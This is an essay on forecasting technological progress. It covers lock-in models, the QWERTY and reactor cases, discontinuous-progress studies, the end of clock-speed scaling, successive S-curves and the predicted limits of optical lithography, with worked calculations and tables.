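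The equation also leaves out most of what might slow the explosion. People have to try the combinations, and the number of combinations soon far exceeds the number of inventors. Cortês and colleagues mention this limit but leave it for later work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites research in which older things lose their ability to generate new ones, which prevents the explosion in some cases. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman analysed a version in which new things appear and disappear at random. When the rates of appearance and disappearance are nearly balanced, chance can determine whether the process takes off or dies out.

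The general idea of the adjacent possible is harder to dispute than the equation, since nobody could have built a microprocessor before there were transistors. A forecaster can use the idea to rule out inventions whose components do not exist, but it is little help in predicting which of the remaining ones people will want.

### A predictable total with unpredictable shares

An urn of coloured balls shows how early accidents can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After n draws the urn holds n + 2 balls, so anyone can forecast the total perfectly.

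The share of red balls, by contrast, depends on which colors are drawn. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white one, and the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. So the chance of two reds in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two whites is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

The same thing happens for any number of draws. The probability of a particular sequence with k red draws and n − k white ones is

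k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!,

whatever order they come in. There are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

probability of k red draws = 1 / (n + 1).

Every number of red draws from 0 to n is therefore equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That value depends heavily on the early draws, because they change the odds of all the later ones. If people chose the color of each added ball by tossing a fair coin instead, the share would always approach one half, because the later tosses would outweigh the early ones.

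The share becomes easier to predict as the urn grows. If the urn has reached 100 balls and 70 of them are red, there is about a 95% chance that the final share of red lies between 61% and 79%. A forecaster who knew nothing useful at the start could therefore make quite a good forecast by waiting.

The urn shows that a total can be predictable even when its composition isn't. This isn't evidence that real technologies behave the same way, because the urn's rules add exactly one ball at each step whichever colour comes up. The choice between real designs might also change how fast the total grows.

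### Arthur's competing technologies

In the urn both colours survive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied a market in which one technology ends up with all the new customers. There are two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each technology also becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it:

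value to a buyer = natural value + r × number of earlier adopters.

A technology's value might rise with adoption for several reasons. Manufacturers may improve a product as they make more of it. Users may also benefit directly from each other. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, for which a track gauge is more useful when more connecting lines use it.

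Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth slightly less than ten earlier adopters. While neither technology leads by ten, all buyers choose the one they naturally prefer, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. As soon as A leads by ten, even the buyers who prefer B choose A. Each of them increases A's lead, so nobody chooses B again and the market is locked in to A.

The lead is a random walk without drift that stops at +10 or −10. Standard results for such walks show that it stops after 100 buyers on average, and that if A currently leads by k, its chance of winning is

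(10 + k) / 20.

A's chance of winning is 50% at the start and 75% when A leads by five. A forecaster who knows every buyer's preferences still cannot tell which technology will win, because the outcome depends on the order in which buyers arrive. But the forecaster can predict from the start that one of the two will win, and can easily forecast new sales after lock-in.

Lock-in can also be inefficient, as another of Arthur's examples shows. Suppose that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it. Chance plays no part here, so anyone who knew the numbers could predict the result. Inefficiency and unpredictability are therefore separate properties, and *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small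 Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, lists them separately.

Arthur suggested, in a passage quoted by the blog Snarkmarket, that there may be "theoretical limits, as well as practical ones" to predicting the economy. This follows from his model if adoption improves a technology without limit. But if the benefits level off before the lead reaches ten, buyers who prefer B will keep choosing it, and the two technologies can share the market.

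### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the typewriters of the 1870s, whose designers arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that its greater speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that was true, typists were locked into an inferior layout designed partly to solve a mechanical problem that no longer existed.

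In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed nearly all the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. The Navy's tests compared groups of typists who were not properly matched, and Dvorak, who served in the Navy during the war, may have been involved in them. In a 1956 experiment for the US government, ten typists needed about 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout to get back to their old speed. Further practice helped a comparison group on QWERTY more than it helped the Dvorak typists. Later ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's layout was only a few per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in the early typewriter market, so its success was not as arbitrary as David suggested.

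They also made a more general objection: if a rival technology were much better, its owner could make money by giving it away to early users or paying to retrain them. So large inefficiencies give somebody a reason to remove them. This argument is good when a single company owns the better technology and can raise enough money, but weaker when the benefits would go to everybody.

On the evidence, QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a much worse technology. This matters to Liebowitz and Margolis, who ask whether markets waste opportunities. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on path dependence defines lock-in in this sense, as "lock-in to something bad, or at least a lock-out of something better". But IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Arthur wrote his 1983 paper, still repeats the older story about both QWERTY and the VHS video format.

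If several keyboards are about equally good, a forecaster cannot use quality to predict which of them will become the standard. The criticism of David therefore makes lock-in look less harmful but does not make the winner easier to predict. In Arthur's main model, too, the two technologies can be equally good, and the outcome is still random.

### Light-water reactors

The nuclear case depends less on users' habits. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. In the 1950s and 1960s this design had serious rivals, including gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France and heavy-water reactors in Canada. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light water won largely because the US Navy had developed it for submarines. This gave it a large head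 start when electricity companies began to order reactors, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready. Cowan reported that it was widely considered inferior to them.

Light water's head start is well established, but its inferiority is much less certain. Nobody built the rival designs on the same scale, so we don't know what they would have cost after the same amount of development. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose light water for Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995. Cowan's explanation relies partly on learning from experience, yet the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose as companies built more plants. Experience may still have helped light water by making it familiar to engineers and regulators, or by keeping costs from rising faster.

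Canada kept its heavy-water design, which shows that lock-in was not complete. A government willing to pay for its own programme could stay on another branch.

The Navy had good reasons for choosing light water, since it wanted compact reactors that would fit inside a submarine. The choice was an accident only from the electricity market's point of view. Someone studying only the economics of power stations in 1950 would have had little reason to favour light water. By the late 1950s, a forecaster who knew about the Navy's programme could have given light water much better odds, as in Arthur's model when one technology is already five buyers ahead.

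### Inventions that people make twice

Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which would be surprising if accidents strongly influenced which inventions occur at all. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once its components exist and enough people are working on the problem.

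This fits well with the adjacent possible, since inventors in different places have mostly the same components to combine. We can also use it to estimate roughly how much a single inventor matters. If independent teams would reach an invention at random, at an average rate of λ per year, then removing the first team delays the invention by 1/λ years on average. If the rate is two teams per year, the average delay is six months.

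The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Ogburn and Thomas collected cases of multiple invention and did not count the inventions that only one person made, so we can't use their 148 cases to estimate what fraction of inventions are nearly inevitable. Some of the inventors may also have known about each other's work. And two inventions with the same name can have quite different designs.

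The integrated circuit is an example of this last problem. Jack Kilby built one at Texas Instruments in September 1958, and Robert Noyce described his own version at Fairchild in January 1959. Without Kilby, the industry would probably have had chips only slightly later. But Kilby's circuit was made of germanium and had fine wires attached by hand, while Noyce's design had metal connections printed on top of flat silicon and was far easier to mass-produce. Moore's 1965 forecast was about chips descended from Noyce's design.

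Geoffrey Dummer, a radar engineer for the British government, foresaw the chip in 1952, when he predicted electronic equipment in a solid block without connecting wires. His attempt to have such a circuit built in the late 1950s did not lead to a working product. The version that succeeded needed a method of making flat transistors that Noyce's colleague Jean Hoerni first demonstrated in 1959.

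## How often does progress depart from its trend?

Progress can rise far above its trend when a new design appears, or fall far below it when an existing design reaches its limits. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) searched 38 technology trends for sudden jumps and found that 12 had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but it had chosen trends that were likely to contain jumps. It did not look for trends that slowed down or stopped. The best-known example in computing is processor clock speed, which rose quickly until about 2004 and then almost stopped rising, while transistor counts kept growing. The physical cause was known beforehand, but the industry's roadmap still forecast rapid growth a year after that growth had ended.

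### Jumps, changes of slope and endings

Suppose a measure starts at 100 and doubles every two years, reaching 400 in year 4. The table compares this trend with three departures from it in year 4. In a jump, one advance multiplies the measure by four, and growth then continues at the old rate. In a change of slope, the doubling time falls from two years to one. In an ending, growth stops.

| | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
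|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 400 | 800 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| Jump | 1,600 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 409,600 |
| Change of slope | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 26 million |
| Ending | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The jump is the easiest departure to notice and causes the least lasting error in a forecast. The old trend is too low by a constant factor of four from year 4 through year 20, so the forecaster only has to correct it once. A change of slope is easy to miss at first. One year after the change, the measure is 1.4 times its old trend, which is within the ordinary scatter of transistor prices, but by year 20 it is 256 times the old trend. An ending produces an equally large error in the other direction.

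### Searching for jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know how likely AI is to improve in a sudden leap, and used other technologies as a baseline. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about 90 suggested cases from friends and readers, through social media questions and a bounty, and by searching for images of abrupt graphs. It then studied cases for which it could find data.

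They converted each advance into years of earlier progress. If a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years' worth. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend the calculation uses doublings:

jump in years = (number of doublings × old doubling time) − years since the last record.

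The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside any plausible continuation of it. They used their judgement to decide this rather than a statistical test.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, because one event can produce jumps in several related trends. The first nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945 that figure rose to about 4,500 times, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

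Other jumps depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But Katja Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow trends. The height of the tallest structures took 7,000 years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, so a 62.5-metre Egyptian pyramid was thousands of years ahead of trend, though the increase was less than fivefold. For a chip trend that doubles every two years, a jump of only ten years would mean a 32-fold improvement, and a jump of 100 years would mean 50 doublings, or about a quadrillion-fold improvement. A trend as fast as Moore's law could hardly contain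 a large jump by this definition. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, though the researchers had only two years of earlier data for image recognition.

Because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, its rate of 12 trends in 38, or 32%, is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower figure. It judges that 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump and assumes that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. The essay suggests that even this may be too high.

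### Ships and the choice of past trend

The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it compared the ship with the British navy's largest warships. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their sizes fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes infinite at a fixed date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and all 17 jumps in the warship record, counted across two measures of size, disappear.

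The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have been a terrible forecast, because it implied that ships would become infinitely large in the 1860s. By Grace's account, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years. The *Great Eastern* also lost money for years as a passenger ship. A forecaster who picks whichever curve removes past surprises can therefore face much larger ones later.

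### The Air Force's speed curve

A similar curve produced one of the most celebrated successes of trend extrapolation. In 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles in history. According to The Technium, the curve pointed to orbital speed within four years and to the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, about 30 years earlier than even enthusiasts such as the writer Arthur C. Clarke had expected.

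An ordinary exponential would not have given that date. Kelly's own figures put the air speed record at 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953, which is growth of about 6.3% a year on the continuous scale. A low orbit requires about 28,000 km/h, so

ln(28,000 / 1,215) / 0.063 ≈ 50 years,

or about 2003. To arrive at 1957, the Air Force's researchers had to include rockets or draw a curve that bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

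The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described such a curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). It started with walking and continued with horses, trains, aeroplanes and missiles. The curve still bent upwards on logarithmic paper, and Stine extended it to conclude that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". His other curves also became infinite before 2000, and from them he inferred that anyone born after that year would live forever, barring accidents.

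The top speed of crewed vehicles has barely risen since Apollo 10 set the record in 1969. NASA's first figure for the Artemis II crew's return from the Moon in April 2026 was 24,664 mph, which NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026) puts 130 mph below that record. The pilot said the capsule's screens had shown 29,839 mph, and NASA had not resolved the discrepancy. Even the higher figure would be an increase of only about 20% in 57 years.

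The success of the 1953 forecast is also less impressive than Kelly suggests. He writes that none of the necessary technology existed, but AI Impacts records a German V-2 rocket reaching an altitude of about 175 km in 1944. Stine wrote after Sputnik and worked closely with a former head of the Air Force office. He says the office drew the curve to persuade people that the Air Force should get moving on space flight. It is hard to know how firmly anyone believed the predicted date before Sputnik.

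### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock ticks at a steady rate, and each tick starts the next step of the processor's work. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 100 million ticks per second (100 MHz) in 1994 to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2022 the fastest desktop processors peaked at just under 6 GHz, whereas the earlier trend would have brought them to about 1,900 GHz by then.

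The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, which had kept heat constant only because engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistor. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt cut from the threshold. Shrinking the transistor does not change this rate, which depends mainly on temperature. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting so much power that engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size.

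The earlier formula for power shows what follows. If all dimensions shrink by a factor k, the voltage stays the same and the clock still runs k times faster, each transistor uses

(1/k) × 1 × k = 1,

which is as much power as before. There are now k² times as many transistors in the same area, so with k at 1.4 the heat doubles in every generation. If designers leave the clock speed alone, each transistor uses 1/k of its former power, and the heat still rises by 40% when all of them are busy.

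Manufacturers therefore stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors in ways that produce less heat. They added memory, most of which is idle at any moment, and put several processors on one chip, so transistor counts could keep rising. A graphics processor Nvidia sold in 2016 had 15 billion transistors, according to *Looking to the Future* (2024), an article about the industry's last international roadmap. That is about 360 times as many as the Pentium 4 had in 2000, or a doubling about every 23 months, although the two chips do different jobs.

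### The roadmap's frequency forecasts

Until its 2000 edition, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors assumed that the maximum clock speed would double with each generation of chips. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, and another factor of about 1.4 came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle.

Steps could not keep getting shorter for long. At the 180 nm node a step lasted about 32 gate delays (the time a signal takes to pass through one simple circuit), and at the next node it lasted 24 to 26. A clock cannot produce clean ticks shorter than six to eight gate delays. If steps had kept shrinking by a factor of 1.4 per generation, the industry would have reached that limit in three or four generations, even with perfect cooling. The roadmap's editors recognised this in 2001, and later editions held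 the step at 12 gate delays.

They were much slower to allow for heat. The 2005 edition still forecast that clock speed would grow as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year, until 2022. In 2007 the editors cut the rate to about 8% and, for the first time, included the limit on a chip's total power among their reasons for slower growth. The 2011 edition seems to have cut the rate again, to about 4%, though it also measured speed differently. To make the forecasts comparable, the table applies each rate to 4.7 GHz, the 2007 edition's figure for that year.

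| Edition | Forecast growth per year | Implied clock speed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17% | 51 GHz |
| 2007 | 8% | 15 GHz |
| 2011 | 4% | 8.5 GHz |

All three figures are too high, the 2005 rate by a factor of nearly nine. The roadmap's figures are an imperfect test of the industry's foresight, because they were partly targets and its editors marked some as having no known solution. An industry that uses its forecast as a target may also be slow to lower it, because the target is supposed to be difficult.

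### Which departures could forecasters have seen coming?

AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a ten-year forecast period has about a 1% chance of including one. The selection of cases raises this rate, but the centuries with few jumps in some of the records lower it, since most of the jumps came after 1800. Large jumps were rare, but on average they supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. The study gives no corresponding rate for trends ending, so we can't use it to estimate how often forecasts are too high.

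Some jumps were foreseeable to anyone who looked beyond the record itself. Aeroplanes were faster than ships for years before 1919, but none could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. When one could, years of gains in speed entered the record for Atlantic crossings at once. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, and the previous record for delivering a weapon that far was 288 knots. Grace points out that someone could have forecast the jump by watching rockets improve, but not from the record of crossings alone.

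A jump can also signal a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap is automatic, because the first point on a much steeper trend line will often be far above the old line.

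Warnings that a trend is about to end have a mixed record. Physicists took the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin, but a material discovered in 1987 superconducted at over 90. According to The Technium, IBM researchers predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that Moore's law would last only ten more years. Moore himself expected it to end at 250 nm, a size that manufacturers passed in 1997. A forecaster who acted on these warnings about Moore's law would have failed to predict most of the growth in computing.

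The warning about clock speed was more specific. Dennard and his colleagues noted in 1974 that leakage would not shrink as transistors did. Engineers could also check with each generation of chips whether voltage was still falling as fast as transistor size, as Dennard's rule required. Past clock speeds were no help, because they were still rising steeply when voltage began to lag.

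## Can branching technology produce a smooth trend?

A technology can split into competing designs, most of which fail, while its overall performance improves at a nearly steady rate. The trend can stay smooth because many small improvements average out, charts of the best available design leave out the failures, and new designs take over as old ones reach their limits. This requires new ideas to keep arriving in time, which a smooth past trend doesn't guarantee. In chip printing, most of the designs that experts favoured failed, and the one that succeeded was more than ten years late. Density kept growing because engineers extended the old method far beyond its supposed limits.

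### Averaging many small improvements

The effects of improvements to a computer often multiply. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the example of a better type of circuit, a better way of wiring it and a better processor design, each of which multiplies performance by its own factor. On a logarithmic scale the effects add instead, and their sum is relatively steady when there are many independent improvements.

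Suppose engineers run 70 small projects a year, each with an even chance of raising chip density by 1%. About 35 succeed in a typical year, so density grows about 32-fold in ten years, with a typical error of 14%. If they instead run one large project a year with an even chance of doubling density, the typical growth over ten years is the same, but the typical error is a factor of three.

The price of a transistor has been less steady than the small projects would suggest. About four independent projects a year, each with an even chance of success, would produce the observed drift of −0.50 a year and volatility of 0.24. The industry had more than four projects, which means many of the shocks must have been shared. Averaging can't remove shared shocks. A recession or a price war affects every manufacturer, and leakage current stopped clock speeds from rising in every processor design at about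 the same time.

### Counting only the best design

Suppose five companies each try a different design for the next generation of chips, and each design has a 40% chance of working. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%.

A chart of the best chip available will therefore show progress in most generations, even though most designs fail. Someone who judged a particular design by the chart would be far too optimistic. A forecaster could also be 92% confident of an advance without any idea which company would make it.

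The calculation depends on the designs failing for different reasons. If all five need the same new material and nobody can make it, the best chip doesn't improve. Keeping five designs going is also expensive, and this duplication may partly explain why research effort had to rise so much.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that any single approach to computing follows an S-curve, and that Moore's law is one of these. He argues that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially because a new approach takes over when the old one nears its limit. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article about reading DNA, also describes the long trends in chips and hard disks as several S-curves added together.

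A simple example shows how this works. Suppose each line of designs improves tenfold before reaching its limit, and a new line, with a limit ten times as high, takes over every ten years. If growth within a line is logistic, the standard formula for an S-curve, then performance t years after the takeover is

P(t) = L / (1 + 9e^(−0.55t)),

where L is the line's limit. A line is at 10% of its limit when it takes over, 50% after four years and 90% after eight. The table shows the performance of the best line in each year, first with every line on schedule and then with the third line arriving in year 30 instead of year 20, and later lines delayed with it.

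| Year | All lines on schedule | Third line ten years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 |
| 24 | 500 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 34 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When new technologies arrive on schedule, the envelope (the curve formed by the best line at each time) rises tenfold every decade. It is never more than about twice as high as a perfectly exponential trend, a small bump on a chart covering a 10,000-fold rise.

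Short records are misleading in this example. A forecaster who extended the growth of the first four years would expect performance of 280 in year 14, but it is 50. Someone in year 10 who extended the growth of the previous two years would expect 17 in year 20, but it is 100. Looking at the next design early may not help either. In year 6 the second line performs at only 1.2, compared with 7.5 for the first, and could easily seem like a failure.

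The delay produces a plateau of about ten years. For the first year or two, the plateau looks like the ordinary slowdown at the end of each line, so the forecaster has little warning. After the plateau, growth returns to its old rate, but performance stays at a tenth of the original forecast.

The damage is smaller if the fourth line doesn't depend on the third. If the fourth line stays on schedule, it overtakes the second in about year 26 and brings performance back to 1,000 by year 30, so the third line never matters. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether later designs build on the delayed one or can skip it.

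Kurzweil's evidence is a record of 49 machines, in which calculations per second per $1,000 kept growing through four changes of approach. Four is a small sample. If we have no idea beforehand how often successors arrive in time, four successes in four attempts suggest a 5/6 chance for the next one, by the same arithmetic as drawing a fifth red ball from the urn. Kurzweil also chose a technology already known for continuing to improve.

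His mathematical model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give exponential growth, but the model doesn't include separate designs, so it can't explain why a successor should arrive on time.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The IEEE roadmap projects that transistors in processors will be stacked only from 2031, roughly a decade later than he expected. However, his measure, calculations per dollar, can also grow without stacking.

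### Six pulses in Intel's chips

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (*PLOS ONE*, 2021), Burg and Ausubel looked for S-curves in real chips. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest chip from Fairchild or, later, Intel and calculated its transistors per square millimetre. They used density rather than transistors per chip because chips were also getting larger, doubling in area every 8.3 years.

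They compared three models using a score called AICc, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Fitted pattern | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two exponential phases | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

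In the six-curve model, density typically grew about tenfold in six years and then hardly at all for at least three, which is close to the worked example. The limits of the curves rise from about 18 transistors per square millimetre for the first to about 9 million for the last. The midpoints of those two curves are 42 years apart, so the limit doubled every 27 months on average. (The published table gives the last limit as 9.95 on a logarithmic scale, but with a range of 6.9 to 7.0, so 9.95 must be a misprint.) Other measurements of density gave a doubling every 26 months for much of the period, so the pulses are compatible with a fairly steady long-run trend.

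The six pulses may not be real. Each S-curve has a growth rate, a limit and a midpoint, so six of them require 18 numbers to describe at most 55 yearly values. With that much freedom, a series of S-curves can fit almost any rising record. Burg and Ausubel acknowledge the risk of overfitting and argue that they reduced it by estimating the timing of the pulses directly from the data. This doesn't help much, because they fitted the curves to the same data. Their program also searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and favored the flat stretches, so it was likely to find some.

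They rejected exponential growth partly because density stayed above or below the fitted line for years at a time. A random walk with drift does this too, and they didn't include one in the comparison. Their result is therefore good evidence against a fixed exponential line, but much weaker evidence for S-curves.

eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* criticizes the analysis for relying on Intel, whose progress later stalled while TSMC and Samsung continued. A chart of the densest chip from any manufacturer might be smoother, because other companies can keep advancing when one pauses.

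Burg and Ausubel also link the pulses to inventions, such as the silicon gate and printing with deep ultraviolet light, though some of these links are loose. Deep ultraviolet printing came into commercial use in the 1990s, but the pulse they link it to has its midpoint in 2008.

For their forecast, they fitted one more S-curve to the midpoints of the six pulses. It suggests that density will level off after one or two more pulses, which they describe as a "speculative leap". The limit of an S-curve is very hard to estimate in advance. Well before its midpoint τ, a logistic curve with growth rate r is approximately

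L × e^(r(t − τ)),

and doubling the limit L while moving the midpoint later by ln 2 / r leaves this unchanged. At the average growth rate of their pulses, 0.8 a year, the shift is only about ten months. Early data therefore can't distinguish a pulse that will soon end from one that will go twice as high.

### When the parts depend on each other

The example of 70 small projects assumed that engineers could improve each part of a chip separately. Often they can't, because changing one part forces them to change others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how this affects the rate of progress.

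In one model, a technology has n parts, and its cost is the sum of their costs. At each step, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and for all the parts that depend on it, d parts in total. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those d parts falls.

With a single part, the mathematics is simple. Suppose its cost c is between 0 and 1, and a new idea is equally likely to cost anything in that range. The chance that the idea is cheaper is c, and a cheaper idea halves the cost on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

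dc/dt ≈ −c × c/2 = −c²/2,

where t is the number of attempts, so cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. When d parts have to change together, all of them must turn out cheap at once, and this becomes rapidly less likely as costs fall. McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 in the simple case. To halve the cost, the inventor must multiply the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). That is a factor of 2 when γd is 1 and a factor of 8 when it is 3. The total number of parts affects how long the slow early period lasts, but not the long-run rate.

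If attempts are proportional to cumulative production, the model gives Wright's law. With γd equal to 3, each doubling of production lowers cost by about 21%, close to the 23% for solar modules. But cost falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts also grows exponentially, which is another way rising research effort could keep a trend straight. With a constant number of attempts per year and γd equal to 3, cost would halve between year 1 and year 8, but not again until year 64.

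Real parts differ in how many others they affect. An inventor can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it. How fast a part improves depends mostly on the easiest of these routes, and the part whose easiest route is hardest determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In a design with four equally slow parts, total cost fell steadily because fluctuations in those parts' costs averaged out. In another, a single bottleneck came to dominate the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The same kind of random search can therefore produce either a smooth trend or long plateaus with sudden drops, depending on the design.

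The empirical study *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* supports the main idea that interactions between parts slow progress. The exact formula is difficult to test because γ is hard to measure separately from d. McNerney and colleagues also assume that inventors search at random and that the links between parts never change. Engineers learn from earlier attempts and often redesign a product to remove a bottleneck. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. The model is therefore most useful for progress within one branch, and can't predict when a new branch will appear.

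### The successors to optical lithography

People can thus forecast a total even when they can't forecast the winning design. In 1980 someone might have forecast the density of chips quite well without knowing how manufacturers would print them. But any such forecast assumes that engineers will keep developing new branches or extending the old ones.

Lithography, the printing of patterns on chips, is a good test. A machine projects light through a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so in the 1970s many experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, explains how they calculated the limit of optical printing. The finest line that a machine can focus is

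resolution = k × wavelength / NA.

Here NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of lens size, and k depends on the resist and other parts of the process. The experts took k to be 1 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 micrometres. They also believed that the image had to stay in focus over a depth of three times the resolution. Since the depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², this requires

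0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA,

which gives an NA of 0.167. The limit was therefore 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres.

The formula was correct, but the numbers that experts put into it changed. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon learned to make larger lenses. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.50. Better resists and process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the laboratory value, the limit becomes

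0.5 × 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.24 micrometres,

six times finer than the original forecast at the same wavelength. Meanwhile X-ray machines, first designed to print lines of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, had to reach about 0.1 to be worth buying. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

By 1994 industry experts had revised their estimate of the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 micrometres and, at the rate of progress at the time, expected it to need replacing within three or four years. They were wrong again, because manufacturers moved to ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 0.248 and then 0.193 micrometres.

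Henderson's case is a problem for the simple picture of successive S-curves, in which each design has a fixed limit. The arrival of a rival technology can sometimes even raise that limit. She cites research on home iceboxes and gas lighting, both of which improved greatly once electric refrigerators and lamps threatened to replace them.

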